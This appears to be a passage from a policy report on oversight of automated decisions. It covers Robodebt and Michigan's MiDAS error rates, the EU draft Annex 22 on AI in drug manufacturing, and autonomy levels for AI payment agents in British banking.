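| Number of cases | About 20,000 a year | 100,000 | About 783,000 planned for 2016–17 |
| Asking the recipient | An officer, with a legal notice if necessary | A letter asking the recipient to phone | An automatic letter sending the recipient online |
| Asking the employer for payroll records | An officer | Nobody | Nobody |
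| Filling gaps in the evidence | An officer could average as a last resort | An officer averaged | The software averaged |
| Raising the debt | An officer | An officer | The software |

Under the old guidelines, officers could average income only "if every possible means of obtaining the actual income information has been attempted". The guidelines also warned that averaging over 12 months gives the wrong result for someone who worked only part of the year. The department therefore knew about the warehouse worker's problem before it made averaging routine.

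Officers could handle so few cases largely because asking employers for records took time. The old guidelines required evidence that a legally recoverable debt existed. When the department stopped asking employers, the burden of proof moved to recipients, who had to show that they didn't owe the money, sometimes for a job six years earlier. The tax office told people with simple affairs to keep records for two years, and the department's own website had told people to keep employment records for six months. Some employers had closed, and former employees, unlike the department, couldn't compel anyone to hand over payroll records.

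The software escalated a case to an officer if it rejected the earnings or documents that the recipient had entered. If the recipient entered nothing, the software averaged their income and raised a debt. People who never received the letter were therefore the least likely to have an officer look at their case.

### The legal advice and the end of the scheme

Government lawyers warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the Social Security Act. In 2018 a private law firm concluded in draft advice that it was unlawful, but the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, did not have the advice finalised. The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, after the Solicitor-General also advised against it.

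Outside oversight did not stop the scheme sooner. Glenn (2017) criticised the letters, the website and the demands for old payslips, but was satisfied that the debts were accurate "based on the information which is available" to the department. He also thought the software's rules reflected the legislation. The Commonwealth Ombudsman (2019) later reported "significant progress" on Glenn's recommendations. An investigation of whether software follows its rules can reach a favourable conclusion even when one of the rules is unlawful.

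A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported in July 2023 that the scheme produced inaccurate results and did not comply with the Act's provisions on calculating income, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by APRA, the country's banking regulator. The commission also heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

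The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, several of them about legal advice. It recommended that a department proposing a new policy state whether the policy needs a change in the law, and circulate any legal advice on that question with the proposal. It also recommended that the Department of Social Services finalise draft advice or record why it hasn't, and thought three months was long enough for either.

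The government had already settled a class action in 2020 and reduced to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging. Compensation is still being processed. In September 2026, AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reported on a planned law to exempt payments to about 125,000 people from tax and from the income tests for benefits. Without the exemption, the compensation could reduce a recipient's current benefits.

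### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

MiDAS looked for discrepancies in earnings, hours worked and other information, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. As in Australia, the periods didn't match, because employers reported wages by the quarter and people claimed benefits by the week. Someone who worked in January and claimed in March could appear to have received wages and benefits at the same time.

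When MiDAS found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account they no longer used. One question was whether the claimant had intentionally given false information. If the claimant did not answer within ten days, the software could record a finding of fraud. It also reviewed old cases, some from 2007, so people could face questions about weeks six years earlier.

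According to testimony to the Maryland General Assembly, Michigan added a 400 per cent penalty, the highest in the country, so a person whom MiDAS accused of fraudulently taking US$2,000 owed US$10,000 before interest. The state could then take money from wages and from federal and state tax refunds, and refer people for prosecution if they didn't pay. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that the fund for penalties and interest grew from a little over US$3 million in 2011 to about US$155 million in 2016, and that the legislature had just used US$10 million of it to help balance the state budget.

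The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped issuing automatic fraud findings in August 2015. A federal court settlement made that change binding in early 2017, according to the agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017).

### What the error rates measure

The agency first reviewed 22,427 findings that the computer had made alone. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) gives the number that were not fraud as 20,965, which is 93.5 per cent. The often-quoted figure of 93 per cent is therefore correct for that batch. The final review, in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), covered more cases and found a lower rate:

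| Findings | Number reviewed | Reversed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone, first batch | 22,427 | 20,965 | 93% |
| Computer alone, final review | 40,195 | About 34,200 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | About 9,900 | 44% |
| Final review in total | 62,784 | 43,928 | 70% |

The Small Business Association of Michigan's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* gives the total, which is consistent with the two percentages, allowing for rounding. If the final review includes the first batch, the other 17,800 or so computer-only findings had an error rate of about 74 per cent. The fairest single figure for the computer alone is therefore 85 per cent.

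"Wrong" here means that the person hadn't committed fraud. In most of the reversed cases, the person had been overpaid but hadn't meant to deceive anyone. They still owed the overpayment, but not the penalty of four times that amount. In others, the person had earned the quarterly wages outside the weeks of the claim.

Staff involvement may not explain why the error rate was 44 per cent rather than 85, because the agency didn't assign cases at random. Investigators may have received the cases that looked most like fraud, and a higher share of those would have been real whoever decided them. If 56 of every 100 cases they received were real fraud, the error rate would be 44 per cent even if they confirmed all 100.

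The 44 per cent figure is also compatible with a very large contribution by the investigators. Suppose they received the same mix of cases as the computer, with 15 real cases of fraud in every 100. If they confirmed those 15 and cleared all but 12 of the other 85 people, 12 of their 27 findings would be wrong, which is 44 per cent. The final review covered only cases that had ended in a penalty, so it left out anyone an investigator had cleared.

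The comparison has further problems. The review excluded people who had appealed, and the agency was judging its own work. Its categories also seem to have changed. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) counted roughly 28,000 cases with "some level of staff involvement" in May, but the August figure was 22,589. To measure the effect of staff, the agency would have had to send a random half of the flagged cases to investigators and have someone else check the outcomes in both halves, including the cases that the investigators dropped. But the 44 per cent does show that an investigator's involvement did not reliably protect the person accused.

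### Would a ladder have prevented the harm?

Under the old Australian procedure, software compared data and an officer wrote every debt, which is rung 1. Averaging became routine in July 2015, but the scheme stayed on rung 1 because officers still made the entries. A ladder based only on who writes to the record would not reflect this change, which was the most damaging one. A year later, the software began to raise debts by itself when people didn't respond. This resembled rung 4 in that a debt took effect unless someone stopped it within 21 days. However, rung 4 relies on a reviewer who sees the pending entry, and the only possible reviewer here was the recipient, who might not know about it, so the system was on rung 7 for anyone who missed the letter.

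The scheme did have stages that resemble promotion. The department ran a pilot on 2,600 people in 2015, followed by the 100,000 cases that officers handled and a limited release of about 1,000 online cases, before the full rollout in September 2016. In the pilot, 69.6 per cent of cases led to a debt, averaging A$2,546.21, and about 2 per cent of people appealed. None of these figures measures whether the debts were correct, since the warehouse worker's false debt would count as a success. When the department wrote up the pilot, reviewers had completed eight appeals and changed the decision in seven.

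The department told Glenn that it had never modelled how many debts averaging would make too high or too low. Its officers had been obtaining payroll records for years, so before the software wrote anything, the department could have taken a thousand old cases, averaged the annual income in each, and compared the resulting debt with the one based on actual fortnightly income. This test would have been a real evidence gate, and averaging would almost certainly have failed it.

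Having an officer approve each debt, as on rung 3, would have helped only if the officer had payroll records or other evidence that the software lacked. An officer told to average income would have reached the software's figure and approved it. The 100,000 cases from 2015 and 2016 come close to showing this, because officers applied the rule by hand and the scheme expanded anyway. Those cases were also a poor test of what came next because, as Glenn points out, they were generally riskier than the remaining cases and everyone who responded had spoken to an officer.

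Michigan's errors would have been easier to catch. If 85 per cent of findings are wrong, a reviewer who phones ten of the accused should find eight or nine mistakes. Even the sampling on rung 6 would have exposed the problem within days if the reviewer had asked about intent and not just confirmed that the wages and the claim overlapped. The agency reviewed the automatic findings in 2016, the year after it stopped making them.

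People who review individual cases cannot correct an unlawful rule. Community Legal Centres Australia notes that many decisions of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal rejected averaging while the scheme continued. Each decision settled one person's debt, and the software kept applying the rule to other people. A medical laboratory, by contrast, must have a procedure for quickly suspending automatic release of results. Robodebt needed someone with the power to suspend averaging and a duty to do so when the tribunal rejected it. The Royal Commission recommended that officials identify significant tribunal decisions and bring them to senior staff, and that the tribunal's successor publish such decisions.

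A ladder with a proper evidence gate would therefore probably have stopped both systems, while one that only required a human approver could have let Robodebt through. But the gate works only if the agency wants to know the answer. The Australian government already had its own written warning and legal advice, and an agency that ignores those can also choose a test its software will pass.

### Appeal as the only override

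Once the software had recorded a debt, the recipient's main protection was to ask for a reassessment or appeal. Appeals corrected few of Michigan's mistakes. People appealed in 4,955 fraud cases, and the final review identified 43,928 wrong findings in cases that hadn't been appealed. Even if every appeal had succeeded, appeals would have corrected only about one wrong finding in ten.

Many people in Michigan had no fair chance to appeal. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports the state auditor's finding that in 2014 the agency failed to give proper notice, so people couldn't file in time. When people did appeal, judges upheld the fraud finding in only 8 per cent of cases. That figure should have been a warning, but it could exaggerate how often the findings were wrong, because people with a strong case are more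 likely to appeal.

Australians missed notices too. Ms B had received a benefit for six weeks after returning from overseas. Centrelink sent her letters to her parents' address, where she had not lived for years. Ms G's letters went to an online account that she had set up only for health insurance. Ms G discovered her debt of A$2,914.20 a few days before giving birth, and the system passed the debt to a collection agency while her newborn was ill. After she sent payslips, an officer reduced it to A$610.07.

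The letter didn't explain that confirming the annual figure could create a debt. Until 20 January 2017, it also lacked the phone number of the officers who could help. In the pilot, only 40 per cent of people contacted the department after the first letter, and half of those accepted the tax data. On those figures, only one in five would have supplied income details more accurate than an average. Ms D understood the problem and asked for a reassessment online. She said she learned by text message at two in the morning that the decision stood. It took payslips and another request to reduce her debt from A$2,203.24 to A$332.21.

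A low appeal rate is poor evidence that a system works, since people who don't know about a decision can't contest it. From February 2017, the department sent notices by registered post, allowed 28 days from receipt, tried to phone people who didn't respond, and accepted bank statements more readily. But it kept averaging income, so someone who received the new letter and was too ill or frightened to deal with it could still end up with a false debt.

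### Australian reform since the Royal Commission

The Royal Commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, with a clear path to review, plain explanations, and rules and algorithms open to scrutiny by independent experts. It also recommended that the government consider giving a new or existing body the power to audit such systems. Services Australia, which now runs Centrelink, says the government has accepted 56 recommendations, fully or in principle.

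Three years later the framework was still in preparation. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reported in July 2026 that the government had given the Attorney-General the job of developing one. Agencies have also been slow to disclose what they automate. IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems* reports that the Information Commissioner's office reviewed 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions and found that only four disclosed doing so.

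Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill of her own on 7 September 2026. According to OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), it would require risk assessments and explanations, and generally prevent agencies from automating discretionary judgements. The limit on discretion alone wouldn't have stopped Robodebt, because calculating a benefit debt isn't supposed to involve discretion. The recovery fee does, since someone has to judge whether the recipient had a reasonable excuse. The risk assessment might have stopped Robodebt if it had included a comparison with real payslips.

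Since November 2025, another tool has decided how much support older people qualify for, using data that human assessors collect. iTnews reports that the assessors can't override the tool, even when it gives less support to someone whose health has got worse, and that the health department has received 834 requests for internal review. The Senate has passed a bill to let assessors use their judgement again, but the lower house had not passed it as of July.

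The government also planned to resume some of its most severe automated welfare penalties in late October 2026. *'Flawed and dangerous' welfare compliance reboot* (Brookes, 2026) reports that the suspensions began more than two years earlier because of IT errors and failures to apply the law correctly. The employment department points to IT changes and better guidance and training, but welfare advocates object that it hasn't shown how it fixed the faulty decisions. The department could answer them by running the corrected system on old cases with known outcomes and publishing the error rate before the penalties resume.

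## Drug manufacturing records and the limit on generative AI

A drug manufacturer must show that its software works before using it, through a procedure called validation. Australia and Michigan discovered the mistakes in their debt software after they had started using it.

The software often writes to a batch record, which lists the ingredients of one batch of a medicine, the equipment, the time of each step, the instrument readings, and who did or checked the work. A manufacturer can't test every vial for sterility, because the test uses up the vial, so it decides whether to sell the batch largely from the record. In the EU, a named expert called a Qualified Person makes this decision and certifies each batch. If an operator fills in a freeze dryer's temperature from memory at the end of a shift, the Qualified Person can't tell whether the drug got too warm. Each entry must therefore be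 recorded at the time of the event, show who or what made it, and be traceable to the original reading.

### Software entries and human signatures

Part 11, the US federal regulation on electronic records, lets software make entries. The manufacturer must validate that the system is accurate and reliable, performs consistently, and can detect invalid or altered records. The system must also check that whoever performs an operation is authorized to do so. An AI model that enters test results should therefore have its own account, limited to those entries. The log should also record the model's version, because otherwise nobody could match an entry to the tests that version passed.

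The model can't sign a record, because a signature belongs to one individual whose identity the company has verified. The company needs written policies that hold people accountable for what they do under their signatures, so a supervisor who signs an AI-drafted entry is responsible for its content. The signature should be labeled "review" or "approval" rather than "authorship", because the supervisor didn't write the entry.

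Part 11 does little to ensure that the supervisor has read the draft. In one continuous session, the first signature needs both a user name and a password, but the password alone is enough for the rest, so someone could approve forty drafts without reading them.

The EU's counterpart is Annex 11 to its guide to good manufacturing practice (GMP). Its substance dates from 2011, and the European Pharmaceutical Review points out that its drafters did not have machine learning in mind. Annex 11 also requires validation and control of changes. Another operator or validated software must check critical data that someone types in. But only a Qualified Person may certify a batch in the system, so batch release stays on rung 3 however accurate the software becomes.

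### The draft of Annex 22

In July 2025 the European Commission and PIC/S, an international association of medicines inspectorates, opened a consultation on a further annex, *Annex 22*, which covers AI. It applies to trained models in critical applications, which directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. Under the draft, these models must be static (they don't learn during use) and deterministic (the same input always gives the same output). Manufacturers should not use generative AI or large language models in critical applications, but may use them for other work if qualified staff take responsibility for checking that the output is suitable.

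The draft doesn't mention AI agents. An agent built on a language model is generative, however, so the exclusion covers it.

Annex 22 was still a draft on 4 November 2026, and the consultation had drawn about 1,300 comments, according to Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), whose inspectors' group is responsible for the text, plans to send a final version to the Commission in the last quarter of 2026 (*The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group*, 2026). That date could slip. The plan has the same date for a revised annex on validation in general, which is now expected in April 2028, according to GMP Publishing's *EMA*.

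### From test plan to rung for a vial inspector

Suppose a factory wants a camera and a vision model to replace the people who look for defective vials. The model records "accept" or "reject" for each vial, and a machine removes the rejects. The figures below are illustrative.

| Subject | What the draft requires | What the factory does |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | An expert in the process describes the task and all common and rare inputs, with subgroups | Lists cracks, particles, low fills, and good vials with harmless bubbles |
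| Acceptance criteria | The expert sets them before the test, at least as high as the performance of the process the model replaces | Demands that the model catch 99% of cracked vials and 90% of those with particles, as its inspectors do, and reject at most 2% of good vials |
| Independent test data | Developers must not have used the data or had access to them, and the company must verify the labels | Sets aside vials that never appeared in training, and has several experts classify them |
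| Confidence threshold | The company considers an "undecided" result when confidence is very low | Sends undecided vials to an inspector |
| Human review | If the company tests less because a person decides, it must monitor that person's performance, and may have to review every output | Tests in full, so that nobody has to check every vial |

To apply the acceptance criteria, the factory must know how well its inspectors perform. Most organisations have never measured this, according to *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* (Drapeau, 2026), an opinion column in a trade magazine. The factory would first have to test its inspectors on a set of vials with known defects.

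The size of the test depends on the subgroups. The draft requires "adequate statistical confidence" but gives no figure. By the calculation used for Utah's prescription pilots, the model would have to catch all of 299 cracked vials to show, at 95 per cent confidence, a detection rate of at least 99 per cent. For particles, it could miss at most four vials in 100. A well-run factory may take years to collect 299 cracked vials, so it would probably crack some on purpose, and these may look different from vials that break on the line.

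A model can also score well for the wrong reason. If most of the cracked vials came from one tray, the model may have learned to recognise the tray. The draft therefore requires the company to record which features of an image led to each decision, for example with a heat map, and to review them before approving the results. It doesn't limit how many vials the model can leave undecided, but the factory should, because the model could otherwise reach its targets by sending every difficult vial to an inspector.

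A deterministic model always gives the same answer for the same photograph, but no two photographs of a vial are exactly alike. The model could accept a vial on one pass and reject it on the next because the vial had turned a few degrees. The factory can measure how often this happens by sending its test vials through several times.

If the model passes, it can commit its decisions without an inspector. The factory must still monitor the model's performance, in practice by having someone inspect a sample, so the model is on rung 6. If the factory has shortened the tests and relies on an operator's decision instead, the model is on rung 3. In both cases the Qualified Person must still release the batch. Until then the factory can correct a wrong acceptance, because the vials are still in its warehouse.

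### A language model that drafts a deviation report

Suppose the freeze dryer gets too warm for twelve minutes with a batch of these vials inside. Staff have to write a deviation report, which describes the event, its likely cause, the risk to the product and the corrective action. The Qualified Person relies on this report when deciding whether to release the batch. A language model could draft it from the sensor log and the operator's notes.

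Drapeau explains why the draft's tests don't suit such a model. The factory can't show that its test cases are independent, because it doesn't know what was in the model's training data. The model's explanation of a conclusion is more generated text, which may not describe how the model reached that conclusion. The probabilities the model assigns to words don't measure whether a statement is true, so they are a poor basis for an "undecided" flag. A vendor that hosts the model can also change it.

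Written reports are also harder to score than vial inspections. Experts can agree that a vial is cracked, but two good investigators may write different reports about the same freeze dryer. The factory could score details such as times, temperatures and lot numbers, but there would be no agreed right answer about the cause.

Whether the exclusion applies depends on how critical the task is. Drapeau distinguishes retrieving and summarising earlier deviations for an investigator from determining the probable cause. The summary looks less critical, but if it omits a fault in the same dryer last year, the investigator may mistake a recurring problem for an isolated one. On a plain reading, the draft excludes language models from critical tasks even if a person approves every word. This is stricter than Germany's rule on official decisions, which lets software prepare a decision for an official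 to make.

Reviewers can miss errors when each draft looks reasonable on its own. The consultant Sachin Bhandari describes in Pharmaceutical Online an AI tool that classified deviations by risk and sent each classification to the quality team, which approved them one by one. When Bhandari and the client later compared several months of results by site, one site had only medium and low risks, though some of its deviations should have been rated high. The tool had been trained on data from a factory that made sterile products, while this site did packaging. When the tool didn't find words such as "sterile", it gave a low score or, at most, a medium one.

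This account comes from one consultant and includes no error rates, but the mechanism is plausible. The draft suggests geographical site as a possible subgroup, so a test plan that followed it would have included deviations from the packaging site. The client now requires a formal change and an assessment before using the tool at a site it hasn't been trained on.

On 2 April 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent a warning letter to Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a small drug manufacturer in Michigan. According to ECA Academy's *Use of AI Agents leads to the first FDA Warning Letter*, the company had used AI agents to write drug specifications, procedures and master production records. Apparently no one reviewed what the agents wrote. A master production record is the template for batch records, so a mistake in it can affect every batch. Bioprocess Online (2026) reports that the company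 had not validated its manufacturing process and told inspectors it didn't know the law required this, because its AI tool had never flagged the requirement.

A reviewer who also didn't know the rule would have approved the same documents. The letter also listed other violations, and Purolea has since stopped making drugs. *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes a lawyer who said the letter doesn't mean that the FDA opposes AI.

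### Whether evidence survives a model update

Validation produces evidence about one version of a system under particular conditions. That evidence supports later use only if the system is still similar enough to the one the company tested, which the company assesses through change control. Under the draft of Annex 22, the company must document any change to the model, the surrounding system, the process or the physical objects that the model examines, and decide whether to retest. It must fully justify any decision not to retest.

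Evidence from one version therefore doesn't carry over by default, but it doesn't become worthless either. For the vial inspector, a sensible division might be:

| Change | What the old evidence still supports | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| New server, same model | Nearly everything | Stored photographs, which should give identical results |
| New lamp above the line | Performance under the old light | The test vials, with new photographs |
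| Vials from another glassmaker | Performance on the old glass | New vials from every subgroup |
| Model retrained on more photographs | The intended use, the acceptance criteria and the inspectors' measured performance | Everything, on vials that the developers haven't used |

The server example is the best argument for deterministic models. If a stored photograph gives a different result after the move, something has changed that shouldn't have. If the model's answers varied anyway, the factory would have to repeat the test many times to tell a change from chance.

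A retrained model can get the same score as before but make different mistakes. Both versions might miss four of the 100 vials with particles, but not the same four. An operator who had learned to look out for the old version's mistakes would then be checking for the wrong ones. Drapeau therefore wants a reviewer's qualification to cover one person, system, version and use, and wants the company to reassess it when any of these changes.

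The factory can reduce the work by running both versions on the line while the old one still decides. If they disagree on 0.2 per cent of a batch of 50,000 vials, inspectors need to look at 100. This finds new mistakes efficiently, but it can't reveal defects that both versions miss.

Repeated testing also makes it more likely that an inadequate model will pass by chance. A model that catches only 90 per cent of particles on average has about a 2.4 per cent chance of missing four or fewer in 100. If the developers try ten such versions, and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 21 per cent. The draft requires the company to record how many times it has used its test data, which would at least make repeated testing visible.

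The same reasoning applies to prescriptions, tax assessments and any other record. A system qualifies for a level of autonomy with a particular version, so an updated one should normally return to prior approval, like the hospital's potassium agent, until it passes the tests again, which may take a day if the change is small. AWS's score for agents covers the last 50 actions, so after an update it would combine results from both versions until the new one had taken 50 actions, unless someone reset it. During that time, the updated agent could keep full access mainly because of the old version's results.

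A manufacturer that uses a language model hosted by a vendor may not know that it needs to retest. Drapeau points out that the vendor can change the model's weights, hidden instructions or safety filters on its own schedule. The manufacturer could require the vendor by contract to give notice of changes, or it could run an openly available model on its own servers and leave it unchanged. Running its own copy would fix the version, but the manufacturer still wouldn't know whether the training data included its test cases.

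### The dispute over the exclusion

Many commenters on the draft objected to banning a type of technology. GMP Publishing's *European GMP Regulations* reports that they want the rules to depend on how critical the task is and how the manufacturer intends to use the model. The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 is closer to that approach, since it calls for assessing a model's credibility for a defined use.

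Drapeau adds that drug makers already control processes that vary, including biological tests that don't give the same result each time and work done by people. This is a good argument against making determinism the dividing line, because a model that misses the same crack every time is deterministic and still dangerous. It is a less persuasive argument for allowing language models. A laboratory can measure how much a biological test varies, but nobody has an equally good measure of how often a language model will invent a cause for a new kind of deviation. Drapeau accepts that varying output, unknown training data and unreliable confidence are together harder to control than variation alone.

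The draft gives no reasons for the exclusion, but EMA's questions to experts indicate its concerns. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*, the page for a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026, asks how reliably guardrails (controls that check or block a model's output) can catch hallucinations and fabricated data, and whether they still work after the model changes. It also mentions high-risk areas where deficiencies are hard to detect and could seriously affect patients. An invented temperature in a batch record is an example, because it looks like a real reading and later tests of the vials may not reveal damage caused by the actual temperature. EMA also asks whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of guardrails and human oversight would be enough.

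EMA is reconsidering its position. Brendan Cuddy, who chairs its inspectors' group, said in *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP* (O'Connell, 2026) that the drafting group would decide whether the text could focus on a model's impact and how to reduce the risks, instead of on whether the model is deterministic or probabilistic. Industry has had ample opportunity to present its views. EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) lists representatives of three industry and professional associations as the presenters for all six topics.

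If EMA relaxes the exclusion, it will need a way to test the person and the model together. Drapeau suggests borrowing from sterile manufacturing, where staff regularly fill containers with a nutrient broth instead of the drug to see whether anything grows. The test covers the room, the equipment and the staff together. A manufacturer could similarly plant a fabricated reference or an altered fact in a draft deviation report and see whether the reviewer finds it under normal time pressure. This would be a proper evidence gate for rung 3 if the planted errors resembled the ones the model makes.

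A rule based on risk would also depend on manufacturers' own assessments of that risk, and they would have the same incentive to choose a low rating as the Canadian departments that assess their own systems. A flat exclusion is crude, but an inspector can enforce it by checking whether a language model is in use. To challenge a manufacturer's risk assessment, the inspector has to understand the model and its tests. EMA's work plan schedules the development of inspector training on Annex 22 for 2026 to 2028.

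## Banking and payments: a regulator adopts a spectrum of autonomy

The board of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how banks and payment firms treat their customers, asked Sheldon Mills, an executive director, to study how AI could change retail finance by 2030. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) classifies AI uses by the part a person still plays, using the five user roles from Feng and colleagues. The FCA has not proposed a ban on language models like the one in the draft drug rules.

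Mills illustrates the roles with savings accounts, from an operator who asks the AI to explain an account's terms to an observer who sets limits beforehand and checks a log afterwards. But his definitions are not exact enough for a ledger. For the approver, the AI "prepares or initiates actions", yet a prepared transfer is a staged write, while an initiated one may already have left the account. Berchem points out in *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* that the observer in the original scale has only an off switch, whereas Mills expects observers to step in when a system leaves its agreed limits. In one passage Mills also wants the FCA to move towards "AI as Approver", although he defines the approver as a person.

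### Forecasts and recommendations

Mills expects leading firms to have AI in almost every part of their business by 2030. He doesn't expect every use to reach the last level, and thinks customers will rarely be observers. These forecasts draw on 140 written submissions, many meetings and a survey of 5,026 British adults. In the survey, 36 per cent said they would definitely or probably use an AI that recommends financial actions. The figure was 30 per cent for an AI that asks permission for each action and 20 per cent for one that acts alone within preset goals.

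People may be more cautious about an actual payment. In a YouGov survey of 2,184 adults for the payment company GoCardless (2026), only 13 per cent said they were likely to let AI pay for something in the next 12 months. The two surveys asked different questions, so the figures don't show that demand has fallen.

Mills thinks existing regulation works well for the first three levels in most areas. One exception is resilience, because many firms already depend on the same few AI providers. The Senior Managers Regime, which makes named executives personally accountable, becomes harder to apply at the approver level. At the observer level, a firm may struggle to prove that anyone had meaningful control.

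Mills's seven recommendations include clearer guidance on accountability and a trusted framework for AI agents. The framework would require a verifiable mandate from the customer, with a stated scope, limits and a way to revoke it. Mills would prefer to build these standards into Open Finance, the FCA's programme for sharing financial data between firms. He proposes no maximum error rate or other evidence requirement that an agent must meet before its user moves from approver to observer.

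None of this is binding. The FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026) makes recommendations and leaves the decisions to the FCA's board and executives, who might not adopt all of them. Mills suggested that the FCA seek new powers, but its head, Nikhil Rathi, told a parliamentary committee in October that it would first use the powers it has, according to The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026).

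### An agent that moves £10,000

Suppose a customer has £12,000 in an account that pays 1 per cent interest. An agent finds an account at another bank that pays 4 per cent and wants to move £10,000, which would earn the customer £300 more a year. The last column gives the likely position under current British law, which normally requires a bank to refund payments its customer didn't authorise.

| Level | What the agent does | Who authorises the payment | Who can stop it | Who bears the loss from a mistake |
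|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Explains both accounts | The customer, in the bank's app | The customer, or the bank if it suspects fraud | Usually the customer |
| 2. Collaborator | Compares accounts with the customer | The customer, in the bank's app | The same | Usually the customer |
| 3. Consultant | Plans the move after asking how much the customer needs for bills | The customer, who enters the payment | The same | Usually the customer, perhaps with a claim against the agent's provider |
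| 4. Approver | Prepares the transfer | The customer, who approves this amount and payee | The customer, by refusing, or the bank | The customer if the payment matches the approval, otherwise usually the bank |
| 5. Observer | Sends the transfer when it finds a better rate | The customer, in advance, by setting limits | The customer, by revoking the mandate in time, or the bank | Probably the customer if the agent kept to the limits, and unsettled if it didn't |

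Level 4 corresponds to rung 3 if nothing leaves the account before the customer approves. Level 5 can correspond to anything from rung 4 to rung 7, depending on whether the customer can block each transfer or checks the log afterwards.

The chance of getting the money back is the same at all five levels. A British bank transfer usually arrives within seconds, and the customer generally can't revoke it once the bank has received the instruction. The sending bank can ask for the money back but can't simply take it from an account at another bank.

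How much this matters depends on where the money went. If it reached the customer's own easy-access account, the customer can send it back the same day. If the agent chose a one-year fixed account, the customer may have to wait or give up interest. If the agent entered a wrong account number, the £10,000 may have gone to a stranger.

### What counts as the customer's consent

At level 5, who bears the loss depends on what the customer consented to. Suppose the customer told the agent to leave £2,000 for bills, but it broke that limit by moving £11,500. If the bank has the limit on record, its software can block the transfer. If the limit exists only in the customer's chat with the agent, the instruction looks valid to the bank, and the customer has to prove that it wasn't.

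Authentication raises a similar problem. Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI and the rewiring of payment regulation* explains that British rules require two independent proofs of the payer's identity, and that the payer must know the amount and the payee. A customer who set limits three weeks ago doesn't know the amount of today's transfer. One possible solution is to let the customer put a payee on a trusted list, so that later payments need no new authentication. If the list held only the customer's own accounts and the savings agent couldn't add to it, the agent couldn't send money anywhere else without new authentication.

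Open banking lets other firms access a customer's bank account with the customer's consent. Britain's largest banks already support variable recurring payments, which let a provider move varying amounts between a customer's own accounts within agreed limits. For savings, Mills therefore goes too far in arguing that open banking can't accommodate an agent that acts over days or weeks, because a person must click to approve. The government proposes a wider right of access to variable recurring payments, according to A&O Shearman's *Modernising UK Payments* (2026). But these payments don't authorise an agent to open a new account or accept its terms.

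The same Treasury consultation, which closed on 6 October 2026, asked how the rules on authentication, consent and liability should change for agents. The government has already decided to revoke the statutory authentication requirements so that the FCA can write more flexible ones.

Public opinion on liability is also divided. In the YouGov survey, 44 per cent thought the agent's provider should put a mistaken payment right, while 22 per cent would hold the payer accountable for having granted permission. Mills predicts that a bank unsure who will pay for an agent's mistakes will ask the customer to confirm every step. That would keep agents at level 4 however accurate they were.

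### Three parties with different overrides

A scale built around one user's role fits a payment poorly, because at least three parties can intervene:

| | Before the money leaves | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Refuses the transfer or revokes the agent's mandate | Claims a refund or asks the recipient to return the money |
| Bank staff | Block the transfer, or delay it for up to 72 hours if they suspect fraud | Correct the bank's own ledger and ask the other bank for the money |
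| FCA | Sets rules and can restrict what a firm does | Investigates the firm and may require it to compensate customers |

In an ordinary bank transfer, the customer approves the payment and software posts it to the ledger without an employee reviewing it. The customer is an approver and the bank's staff are at most observers. With a savings agent, these roles could be reversed, with the customer only checking a log while an employee approves every transfer above £5,000. Calling either arrangement "level 4" or "level 5" describes only one of the two parties, so a bank should record a level for each.

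In Mills's table of front-office examples for firms, the person involved changes between levels. At level 1, that person is a financial adviser or a call-centre worker, but at level 4 the customer authorises a savings switch. A reader therefore can't tell from the row whether the adviser has lost control or was never involved.

The FCA needs its own override because some failures are invisible to customers and to clerks who look at one payment at a time. Mills warns that many agents using similar models could behave alike. Suppose 200,000 customers' agents each move £10,000 out of the same bank on one afternoon. Every transfer is within its customer's limits, but the bank loses £2 billion in deposits.

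The scale can also miss a change in the software. Mills distinguishes autonomy from automation, and reasons that adding AI to an already automatic loan assessment has little effect on autonomy because the person's role stays the same. A learned model may still make different mistakes from the rules it replaces. Similarly, the same officers kept making the entries when Robodebt switched to routine averaging.

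### The controls banks apply to any writer

Banks have long assumed that anyone who writes to a ledger may be careless or dishonest, so they rely on four controls that don't depend on the writer's good judgement.

Banks separate entry from approval, so one employee enters a large payment and another releases it. If *e* is the share of entries that are wrong and *m* is the chance that the checker misses a wrong one, the share of all payments that are wrong and still go out is *e* × *m*. If an agent gets 1 per cent of 100,000 transfers wrong and a separate checker misses 5 per cent of those errors, 50 of the 1,000 wrong transfers go out. If the same model does the checking and repeats its own misreading 80 per cent of the time, 800 go out.

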